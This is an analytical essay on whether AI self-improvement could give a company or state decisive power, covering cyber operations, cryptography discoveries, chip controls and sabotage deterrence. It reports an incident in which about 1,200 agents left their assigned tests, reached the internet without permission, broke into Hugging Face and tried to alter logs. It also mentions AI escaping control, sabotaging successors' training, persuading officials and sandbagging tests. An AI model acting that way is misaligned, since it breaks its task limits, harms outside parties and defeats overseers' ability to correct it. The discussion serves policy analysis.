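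Choosing what to test may be harder for AI than testing it. Salvaggio describes a study that gave AI agents the research questions, but not the text, of unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The human researchers then graded the agents' work. The agents could build the software for experiments, but they didn't respond to feedback and kept following approaches that had clearly failed. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions gives Patel's view more support, since Claude's record improved within months. But the comparison's 64% figure covers individual decisions, and the agents in the study failed at combining decisions over a whole project.

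### From test scores to gigawatts

A faster rise in test scores doesn't measure intelligence per gigawatt, and it can be converted into effective compute only by assuming that a point on Anthropic's index is worth the same as a point on Epoch AI's. In the conversion that Cunningham and colleagues use, a tenfold increase in effective training compute adds about 15 points. Anthropic's old pace of 15 points a year would then correspond to a tenfold increase each year. Its recent pace of 29 points would correspond to a nearly ninetyfold increase, because nearly doubling the pace on this scale nearly squares the yearly gain.

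These gains include the effect of larger training runs, so software accounts for only part of them. They also concern training, while inference limits the number of minds per gigawatt. The index gives two models the same score if they do equally well on the tests, even if one uses ten times as much electricity. If Mythos is larger than its predecessors, as the leak suggests, it could raise Anthropic's score while reducing the number of copies a gigawatt can run.

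If inference efficiency triples each year, as estimated earlier, a 27,000-fold gain would take about nine years. If that rate had doubled on a logarithmic scale, efficiency would rise ninefold a year and the same gain would take less than five years. METR's published figures don't show whether this has happened. To find out, researchers would need to track how much electricity each new generation of models uses to do the same research task to the same standard.

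## How an efficiency lead could become power over other states

Rival states would find it even harder than researchers do to tell how much thinking a company gets from its electricity. They can count data centres, estimate how much electricity each one uses and track chip sales, much as they count ships and missiles to compare conventional forces. But better software can make a developer's AI more powerful without changing the size of its data centres or their electricity bills. If a developer had 1% of the world's AI chips and software a thousand times as efficient as everyone else's, a rival that counted only chips would think it unimportant, even though it would have ten times the effective compute of all the world's chips running the old software.

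A completely unknown leader is less likely, because the feedback loop needs chips for experiments. Davidson and colleagues expect whoever starts with the most chips and the best algorithms to go fastest. It is more plausible that a well-known company will turn out to be much further ahead than outsiders would guess from its data centres. Even METR, with eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's records and staff, reached only a tentative view of how much AI was speeding up the company's progress.

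### What counts as a decisive advantage

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as enough power for "complete world domination". An actor must therefore be able to overpower all its rivals even if they join forces, not just any one of them. The definition requires only the ability to dominate, so an actor could have the advantage and never use it.

A temporary lead can be enough if the leader has time to turn it into something rivals can't undo. A company nine months ahead could finish an attack on computer networks that takes three months to prepare, but not a missile defence that takes five years to build, unless its lead kept growing.

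Policy researchers disagree about whether anyone could gain a decisive advantage from AI. According to Clark, RAND lists this as one of five main uncertainties for American strategy. Acting alone might make sense if the United States could gain and keep such an advantage. If it is impossible, for example because the technology spreads too easily, nobody could use AI to dictate terms to the world.

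In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people, would probably provide a decisive military advantage. He expected AI to automate AI research by about 2028 and then speed up every other field. A billion superintelligent researchers might do a century of research and development within years. They would solve robotics, and robot factories would build more robot factories. Existing armies would then be as outmatched as a nineteenth-century brigade facing a modern one.

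Aschenbrenner suggested that AI could also give a state power in ways that don't require factories. Superhuman hacking might disable an enemy's forces, and AI could persuade generals and voters. He compared this with Hernán Cortés, who conquered an Aztec empire of several million people with about 500 Spaniards. But Cortés also had many thousands of Indigenous allies, and smallpox killed much of the Aztec population during the war. The comparison suggests that technology and diplomacy are valuable, but not that a tiny group can conquer a state without other people's help.

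Aschenbrenner also predicted that by 2026 or 2027, AI systems doing engineering work, though with some blind spots, would speed up work by 1.5 to 2 times. This roughly matches METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic. His military claims remain untested, and their plausibility depends on how an AI's thinking could be turned into power over other states.

### Cyber operations

Cyber operations involve the fewest physical steps. An attacker has to find a flaw in a system, write a program to exploit it, get the program into the right network and keep access until it is useful. AI could do nearly all of this from its owner's data centre, with thousands of copies searching different systems for flaws at once.

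In *Cyber chief*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says it expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. It blames "tech on the cheap", which has left old weaknesses for AI to find.

Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as one area where a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. They add that digital defences can also improve at the speed of AI, since a system that finds a flaw can often help fix it. Installing the fix may take longer. A cloud company can update its servers within hours, but a power station may run the same control software for years.

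Even a successful cyberattack might give only a brief advantage, because victims can disconnect machines, restore backups and fix the flaw that let the attacker in. To overpower other states, the leading state would have to disable many separate military systems at about the same time, then follow up with physical force before they recovered. It also couldn't rehearse on the real networks without risking discovery.

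### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Cryptography protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that are too hard in practice to solve without the key. If somebody finds an easier way to solve one of these problems, every system that relies on it becomes weaker at once.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately discovered flaws in some of the cryptography used online while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

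The public had learned of the findings in pieces. On 2 December, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported a statement by the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics that researchers expect to withstand future quantum computers.

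The next day, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Anthropic had added to the confusion that week by publishing unrelated research on a theoretical attack against the newer cryptography. According to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) in *The world is not ending*, the conflicting warnings rattled markets, and the companies and the government coordinated their statements to calm people's fears.

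Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, calling the discovery new and valid. Whitehouse referred questions about the discoverer's identity to the NSA.

For a time, two private companies held the kind of knowledge that people usually associate with intelligence agencies. They decided whom to tell, and a close US ally found out through the US government. Nobody could have inferred the discoveries from the size of the companies' data centres.

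This knowledge gave the companies strategic importance, but not power over a state. They reported it to the government, and nothing they have published shows that they could read anyone's messages. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. As long as the methods remain secret, outsiders can't judge how much time or computing power an attack would take. The findings aren't evidence of a software explosion, because a model can discover a mathematical weakness without making its successor more efficient. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and cyber operations long before it does so generally, which would give society more time to respond.

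Neither company could count on being the only one with such knowledge for long. Both found weaknesses within months, and they noted in their statement that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research. The findings will also lose value as users replace the affected cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, although the deadline for the country's highest-priority systems is the end of 2030.

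Changing the cryptography doesn't protect data that someone has already copied. According to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), the NSA has revealed that America's adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later. If a secret method made that decryption practical, its owner might be able to read years of old messages.

### Intelligence, planning and persuasion

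Old messages are useful only if somebody can find the important ones. A large AI workforce could read them all, compare them with satellite images and financial records, and look for patterns that human analysts had missed. It could also test thousands of military or diplomatic plans against simulated opponents. None of this requires new factories, so the benefits could arrive soon after the models became good enough.

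But analysis can't recover information that nobody collected. A ruler may never write down a decision to fight, and an opponent who suspects surveillance can plant false documents or change plans. Even a perfect plan has to be carried out physically, and a fleet may need two weeks to cross an ocean.

People also have to carry out the plan, and AI might help win them over. Chan and colleagues worry that someone with privileged or secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers. The AI would have to reach those people, learn what motivates them, gain their trust and get them to act. A company that already supplied a government's AI advisers would have begun the first three steps.

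Messages can go out in seconds, but institutions usually respond more slowly. A minister who has changed sides may still need support from colleagues and civil servants, and a vote in parliament. It is also unclear how much more persuasive a very intelligent system could become. A valid proof is correct whether or not anyone accepts it, but persuasion depends on a person who can refuse to listen, ask a friend or consult another company's AI. Warnings about superhuman persuasion are more plausible for a few officials who depend on one system than for whole populations.

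### Weapons and factories

Weapons take longer, because they have to be designed, tested and manufactured, and people have to be trained to use them. Suppose a new weapon normally takes ten years, four of which go into design and analysis. If AI did that part in a week, the weapon would still take about six years.

AI could shorten the rest too, by simulating some tests and choosing parts that existing factories can make. It could also improve equipment that armies already have, for example with better drone software. But Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, since experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation all take time.

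Aschenbrenner thought a lack of robots would cause a delay of a few years at most. He believed robotics mainly lacks good algorithms, which an automated research workforce could supply. His estimate includes time to test robots physically and to manufacture the first ones before they can build their own factories. By his estimate, a leader who needed robots would have to stay ahead for more than nine months.

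Biological weapons depend less on factories. As Chan and colleagues point out, a virus copies itself and spreads, while a vaccine has to be manufactured and distributed to each person. AI could therefore speed up an attack more than the defence against it. The maker of a disease could use it to destroy or threaten, but not to govern anyone, and it could spread to the maker's own population.

Faster research could also favour defenders. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI might make the world more stable if it advanced most in fields where defence is easier than attack.

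### Nuclear retaliation

A state with nuclear weapons can deter the leader in AI without matching its intelligence, as long as enough of its warheads would survive an attack to do unacceptable damage in return.

To remove that threat, the leader would have to destroy or disable nearly all the warheads before launch, or stop them in flight. If an opponent launched 200 warheads, a defence that stopped 95% of them would let ten through, and one that stopped 99% would let two through. Aschenbrenner suggested that superintelligence might make laser-based missile defence invulnerable. The leader would still have to build the system in large numbers and trust it without having tested it against a full attack, and rivals might strike before it was ready.

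AI might also help an attacker find hidden submarines or interfere with the systems that carry launch orders. These methods would have to work against almost every weapon on the first attempt. The defender could make this harder without advanced AI, for example by building more warheads, moving them more often or keeping launch controls off computer networks.

Nuclear retaliation is therefore a strong objection to the idea that superior thinking could quickly lead to world domination, but a weaker one to the idea that the leader could get there slowly, by growing richer than everyone else without ever attacking.

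### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* defines explosive growth as world output increasing by more than 30% a year. At 30%, output doubles in under three years. By comparison, output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900.

If all countries grew at the same constant rate, however fast, their relative sizes wouldn't change. Forethought examines what would happen if growth kept accelerating because AI and robots did all the work. An economy could then spend its output on more machine workers, who would produce still more output. In a simple version with no trade and no copying of technology, each economy follows this equation:

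output after t years = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's starting output, and k determines how strongly size speeds up growth. The table shows two economies that start with outputs of 60 and 40, with k set at 0.001. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
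| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

Under this equation, the larger economy's output would become infinite before the end of year 17, so the equation must stop working before then. By that point, the lead is already overwhelming. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect growth to speed up significantly if AI can do all human work.

Trade makes such a lead harder to get, because countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the other countries could form a bloc with the remaining 75% and outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need to start with more than half of world output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce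 more than half.

But no country makes everything it needs. American companies would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before they could make advanced chips without it. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output by two thirds, which would leave their shares of world output unchanged. A leader that expected its economy to double every year might accept that loss.

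The assumption of equal losses favors the leader. If the leader started with 60% of world output and shrank to a third of its former size, while the rest of the world lost only a fifth, the leader would produce 20% of the original world output and the rest of the world 32%. The leader would no longer have the majority that the argument depends on.

Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. An American company could make money sooner by having its AI direct German workers in German factories than by waiting for new factories at home. If those workers built robots, the robots would be in Germany and could build the next generation of robots there.

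A bloc might also hesitate to set a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and a single country could use its government to stop part of its economy from breaking away.

Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop others from copying its technology. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post thinks even a small nation could do it with a head start of years, or perhaps months, as long as other countries didn't attack it or impose a very strong embargo.

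An economic lead could become permanent if a country used it to claim resources in space that nobody controls yet. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. A country that produced 90% of world output might claim 90% of the solar system's resources, and it would keep them even after its rivals caught up in technology. Claiming them would require a huge space industry, so this could only extend an advantage the country had already built on Earth.

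### How each kind of explosion would spread power

Which feedback loops drove the progress would determine how much the owner of a self-improving system depended on other people. Davidson and colleagues compare three cases. They leave out human obstacles, such as regulation and conflict, when estimating the chance that progress would accelerate.

| What drives progress | Who controls it | Countries most likely to take part | Concentration of power | Chance of acceleration |
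|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Owners of AI chips and algorithms | United States | Potentially very high | About 50% |
| Software and chip technology | The same owners, with indirect influence for the chip industry | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | Lower | About 75% |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | The same owners, the chip industry and much of the wider industrial base | The countries above, China, the Gulf states and many others | Low | About 90% |

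A software explosion needs no new chips, so it could concentrate power in a single country, or even a single company, if it were large enough for the leader to pull far ahead.

If further progress required better chips, companies such as TSMC and ASML, or the governments that regulate them, could slow it by withholding cooperation. If it required many more chips, the owners of mines, power stations and construction firms would also gain influence. Davidson and colleagues think a need for many more chips might favour countries that can expand industry quickly, including authoritarian ones with few restrictions on building.

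A software explosion is thus the type most likely to concentrate power, though they consider it the least likely to accelerate. Even if it later slowed down, it could affect who controlled the next stage. In their fastest scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI then finds ways to shorten the delays in making chips and building factories, so industrial growth starts quickly too.

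A leader in that position might take over much of the industrial stage before other countries could use their factories and materials to bargain. If the delays remained long, the leader would have to make deals with those countries. How concentrated power becomes therefore depends partly on whether the leader can build what it needs before it loses its lead in software.

### States, companies and AI systems

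In the forecast, power goes to whoever controls the most capable system. That could be a government, a company, a small group inside either one, or nobody, if people have lost control of the system.

A state already has armed forces, police and the right to tax, so it can turn good ideas into force more directly than a company can. It may not have the best AI, though, since private companies develop the leading models. To use those models, it would have to buy access, compel the companies to cooperate or take them over.

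A government with the technology would still need human cooperation. Soldiers can refuse orders, officials can delay or reveal them, and workers can strike. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important state functions could reduce the number of people whose cooperation someone needs to seize or keep power. AI could take over office work before robots can replace soldiers, so officials might lose their ability to resist before soldiers do.

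The same change could upset the balance within a government. Courts and legislatures can restrain a president or prime minister only if they can follow what the executive is doing. If the executive had far better AI, it might act faster than they could investigate. Chan and colleagues suggest giving the other branches their own AI tools. They also warn that a badly designed power to slow AI research could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one.

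A company faces the opposite difficulty, since it may have the best AI but lacks an army and most of the physical equipment it would need. Forethought considers whether one company could still outgrow the world. It would first have to gain a monopoly on leading AI, and then more than half of the world's productive equipment and buildings, which are worth about $400 trillion in total. If it acquired $1 trillion of these and doubled them every month for nine months, it would have:

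$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

Forethought estimates that, just after AI becomes able to do all human work, this kind of capital would take about a year to double. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world built nothing in the meantime. Forethought later added that a software explosion could make much faster doubling more plausible, because AI would be more advanced by then. Overall, it considers the outcome unlikely but possible.

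Governments would have strong reasons to intervene long before a company outgrew them, because that much industry could also produce weapons. But a company could gain considerable influence without growing that large. If ministries, hospitals and armed forces depended on its models, officials would hesitate to switch those models off.

An AI system would hold power itself if people could no longer correct it or shut it down, even if they still legally owned it. Chan and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 internal agents were supposed to take cybersecurity tests separately. Instead, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions.

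Those agents were far from controlling a state, but OpenAI failed to keep them within their assigned task even though it owned them. More capable systems might keep running on computers outside their developer's control, or interfere with the training of their successors so that the successors also pursued the wrong goals. A government could therefore gain an advantage over every rival and then lose control of the AI that provided it. The AI would still need electricity, working chips and repairs. Until robots could provide these, it would depend on people who might refuse to help.

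## Whether rivals could copy, outspend or attack the leader

Suppose a leader has 5% of the world's AI computing power and software 100 times as efficient as everyone else's, while its largest rival has 60% of the computing power and ordinary software. If all the world's chips running ordinary software count as 100, the two sides have this much effective compute:

leader: 5 × 100 = 500

rival: 60 × 1 = 60

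The leader's total of 500 is more than eight times the rival's 60. If the rival then copies the leader's software, its total rises to 60 × 100 = 6,000, which is twelve times the leader's, even though the leader's own system works as well as before.

The rival could catch up by copying only part of the software, because it would need just an 8.3-fold gain in efficiency, a little under one of the leader's two orders of magnitude. Outspending the leader would take longer. If the rival's stock of chips tripled every year, as the world's did in 2025, the rival would need almost two years to catch up by buying chips alone, even if the leader made no further gains.

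### What a lag is worth

Copying also takes time, and the leader keeps improving meanwhile. If both sides follow the same path and the rival is some months behind, the leader's advantage in efficiency is:

advantage = (yearly gain in efficiency)^(lag in years)

If efficiency rises tenfold a year, a leader three months ahead of a rival is about 1.8 times as efficient (10^0.25). If efficiency rises tenfold a month, the same lead makes it 1,000 times as efficient (10^3).

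| Gain in efficiency | 3 months behind | 6 months behind | 9 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.3 times |
| 10 times a year | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 5.6 times |
| 10 times every 3 months | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 10 times a month | 1,000 times | 1 million times | 1 billion times |

Anson Ho's best guess is that AI efficiency has recently improved about tenfold a year. At that pace, a rival with twelve times the leader's chips could be three months behind and still have almost seven times the leader's effective compute. If efficiency instead improved tenfold a month, the same three-month lead would give the leader 83 times the rival's effective compute. To offset the rival's chips, the leader would need to be 13 months ahead at the slower pace but only 33 days ahead at the faster one. Ord argues more generally that self-improvement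 widens the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, which makes it more likely that one side takes everything.

At the fastest pace, the leader's software would improve tenfold every month and within a year use up all 12 orders of magnitude of improvement that Forethought estimated were possible. As the software neared that limit, the rival would catch up, and the rival's larger stock of chips would matter again. A leader with few chips would have to use its temporary lead to gain a permanent advantage before then.

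### How software reaches rivals

AI companies used to publish many of their improvements. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attributed the change to competition and worries about misuse. They thought efficiency gains were by then spreading mainly through employees who changed companies.

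An employee who joins a rival can remember which designs worked and, just as usefully, which failed, but can't as easily bring training data that cost billions of dollars. If much of the past progress came from data, hiring that employee gives the rival only part of that progress. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people may also understand the newest methods, so employees who leave would have less to pass on.

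Rivals can make the same discovery themselves, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the weaknesses in cryptography. It doesn't always happen quickly. If nostalgebraist is right that large-scale training in reasoning sped up both companies' progress, Anthropic got the benefit about a year and a half after OpenAI, even though OpenAI's models had visibly improved.

Theft could be much faster. A model with a trillion parameters, stored as eight-bit numbers, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, states and even large terrorist groups may try to steal the parameters of very capable models. The thief would get the model as it was that day, without the data or methods behind it. But if the model could do AI research, a rival with twelve times the chips could run twelve times as many copies to rediscover those methods.

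Rivals who can use a model only as customers can also distil it, by training their own model on its answers. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information and The New York Times, lists distillation as one of three ways Chinese developers have relied on American technology, along with smuggled Nvidia chips and Nvidia chips rented in data centres outside China.

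Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively in September 2026. Chinese researchers say the companies' newest models leave a kind of statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. According to Parekh, DeepSeek researchers estimated in October that the best Chinese models were three to six months behind the best American ones, and that the gap could grow to nine months if distillation became impossible. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a nine-month gap would give the Americans a 5.6-fold advantage, up from 1.8- to 3.2-fold. This conversion is rough because the researchers were comparing the models' capabilities, not their efficiency.

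Some developers release open-weight models, which are free to download. Anyone who downloads one can run it and study its architecture, and the developer can't take it back. Chan and colleagues cite a finding by Edwards and Emberson (2026) that open models trail the best closed ones by four months.

A leader could prevent both distillation and open release by keeping its best system for its own research. Chan and colleagues note that companies already use such systems internally before releasing them. Rivals would then have to rely on theft, former employees and their own discoveries. But a system with no customers earns nothing directly, and a leader with 5% of the world's chips would need money to buy more.

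### Wider access and the advantage of size

When an improvement does reach everyone, it helps small developers and large ones in different ways. Pilz and colleagues describe this with a simple model:

performance = f(g(spending))

Cheaper chips provide more computer operations per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance from each operation. A given level of performance therefore costs less, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect.

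In one thought experiment, a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual all start out unable to build a model with some new ability. As efficiency rises, the large investor becomes able to build one first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual has the ability, the large investor has moved on to better ones.

The costs of real models fit this pattern. The cost of training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021. Meanwhile, the most advanced models became more expensive to train. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million.

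Shared progress therefore doesn't produce equality. If the rival in the example copied the software and both sides then made another tenfold gain, the rival would still have twelve times the leader's effective compute. A small state could run what had been the world's best system a year or two earlier, but so could everyone else. This wide access would matter most for abilities that become dangerous once a system reaches a certain level, even if better systems exist, such as designing a disease.

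Pilz and colleagues make an exception for tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra computing power gives the largest companies almost no advantage at that task. Small advantages can matter much more in direct contests. A slightly faster trader can take the whole profit, and some military contests may be similar. Pilz and colleagues also anticipated the feedback loop in a footnote, where they noted that a company with the best models could use them as automated researchers to raise its efficiency further.

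### Who has the chips

Public estimates track ownership of AI chips better by company than by country. Epoch AI finds that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of their chips are abroad or rented to foreign customers, but the rival with 60% in the example still looks more like a group of American cloud companies than like China.

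China's own chips come mainly from Huawei. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 Ascend 910C chips, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s at about 0.76 of an H100 each.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Together with Huawei's 910Cs, the million makes about 1.7 million, roughly what OpenAI alone was using in December 2025. The true total is higher, because this sum leaves out Nvidia chips inside China, older Huawei models and chips from other Chinese makers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues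 that the US government needs better information to know how China is using computing power, for example from rules that make cloud companies identify their customers.

Even a partial count at a single site takes a lot of work. For *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They measured the cooling equipment to estimate how much power each building could use, and excluded one zone that had too little cooling for modern AI chips. Coloured "ghosts" around the cooling fans in some images suggested that the fans were turning and the buildings were in use. They used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

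Cottier and Bye estimate Horinger's computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Memphis. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

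The running buildings use about 170 megawatts for computing, so the site gets roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt. A typical mix of Nvidia chips gets about twice as much. China has plenty of electricity, and *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates it ahead of a group of countries it calls the G7+ in energy, far behind in chips and cloud computing, and equal in models. If the models are equal, Chinese developers must be making up for their shortage of chips with efficient software, what they learn from American models, or both. DeepSeek's estimate of a three-to-six-month gap is less favourable to China, but that is still small for such a large difference in chips.

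### What better software does to chip controls

The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and in November 2026 it extended those restrictions to chips that Chinese companies use remotely. The Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026) says the rule should stop companies from avoiding the restrictions through data centres in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres using controlled chips now need a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

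According to Parekh, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power from data centres outside China, and it has dropped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. Existing data centres have 90 days to obtain licences. The forecast of 2.8 million rented H100-equivalents came out before the rule, so it may now be much too high.

The faster software improves, the shorter the delay such controls cause. If they leave a country with a 25th of the chips it needs to build a system, it can still build the system once software is 25 times as efficient. That takes 2.9 years if efficiency triples every year, 17 months if it grows tenfold a year, and about six weeks if it grows tenfold a month.

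The controls still preserve a relative advantage. If both countries have the same software, the one with 25 times the chips has 25 times the effective compute, however efficient the software becomes. It can run more copies and test more ideas. A shortage might push Chinese developers to find efficient methods sooner, as Parekh expects, but finding them takes experiments, which also need chips. Controls are therefore better at limiting what a rival can do at scale than at preventing it from gaining a particular ability.

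Memory may hold Huawei back even more than the chips themselves. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of it in 2028 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these gaps would limit Huawei to about 1% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would reach only about 11%. At 1%, China would need software 100 times as efficient as its rivals' to match them using only Huawei chips, and it would have to keep that software secret.

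Rules that depend on training compute have a similar weakness. A law covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations would miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models. If training efficiency tripled every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about two years. The regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but the law would cover more and more small developers. The law would also miss a company that used most of its chips for experiments and running automated researchers, since neither counts as training.

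Chan and colleagues suggest basing the strictest reporting and auditing rules on ability instead. The rules would cover companies whose systems are among the best at AI research or exceed some meaningful level of skill at it, and they would still apply after a sudden gain in efficiency. But research ability is harder to measure than the number of operations, which regulators can count from a company's records. Measuring it takes tests that experts may dispute and that a model may do badly on, accidentally or on purpose.

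### Threatening to sabotage the leader

A state that can neither copy the leader's software nor outspend it might try to stop the leader by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence based on that possibility. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

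Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing to build superintelligence endangers every state if it loses control of its AI, and can threaten its rivals' survival if it keeps control. The rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, with anything from a covert cyberattack to a missile strike on a data centre. If every state expects this response, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They combine it with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to strengthen each country's own AI industry.

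The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on timing. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, and a nuclear attack is hard to miss. Under MAIM, a state would have to strike before anyone had attacked it, based on an estimate of how fast a rival's research was progressing.

Such estimates are hard to make. The estimate of Horinger's chips has a fourfold range, and software is even harder to judge from outside. Epoch AI's public database covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to its *AI data centers* (2026). Governments have spies and better satellites, but a hostile intelligence agency would probably still know less than METR, which could estimate Anthropic's pace only roughly even with the company's cooperation.

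It is also unclear what should provoke an attack. Claude already leads more than a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, so a ban on AI contributing to AI research would prohibit what leading companies do now. A limit on the speed of progress would address the danger more directly, but only the company has the figures to show whether it has crossed that limit. If the limit is vague, the leader might cross it by accident, or a rival might use it as an excuse for an attack it already wanted to make.

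Even a successful attack might achieve little. In the two-actor example, the rival would have to destroy 88% of the leader's chips to reduce the leader's effective compute to the rival's level. If the leader had kept a copy of its software, it could start again on rented chips. A project using 1% of the world's chips needs only about 0.2 gigawatts, which it could spread over several sites. If software efficiency were rising tenfold a month and a rival took three months to detect the project, agree on a response and prepare it, the software would become a thousand times as efficient in that time.

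An attack could also start a war. The victim might retaliate against the attacker's data centres or power stations, and both sides might have nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage is designed to look accidental, so a country could mistake an ordinary accident for an attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a critique published in a RAND newsletter, objects to relying on threats of preventive war to control AI. It recommends mutual restraint, assurances between rivals and greater resilience. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), also from RAND, treats the threat of sabotage as the proposal's most notable element.

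Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the great powers are already in this position, since a state that feared for its survival might attack whether or not anyone had recommended it. If so, discussing limits openly is safer than letting each side guess. The threat could also work without perfect information, because a leader that doesn't know what its rivals have found out may hold back. And a feedback loop that needs a lot of compute for experiments would have to run in large data centres, which are easier to find and damage. MAIM is much more workable in that case than in the one the forecast describes, where a small share of the chips is enough.

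*AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove the problem of hidden software. In its scenario, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Each government also deliberately leaves its computing power open to destruction by the others. If everyone has the same algorithms, effective compute depends only on chips, which inspectors can count. The drawback is that dangerous methods become public too, and any state that secretly kept a better method would gain more from it than before.

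### RAND's plan to keep options open

*AI 2040* commits governments to one course. RAND's 2026 strategy paper for the United States, which Clark summarises, recommends against choosing yet, because too much about the next stage of AI is unknown. Its "Freedom of Action" strategy would have the country spend money now so that it can change course later. RAND compares seven possible courses:

| Family | Strategy | What the United States would do |
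|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress others |
| Coexistence | Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with a group of countries that includes China |
| Coexistence | Preparedness | Coordinate informally, report incidents and prepare to recover from them |
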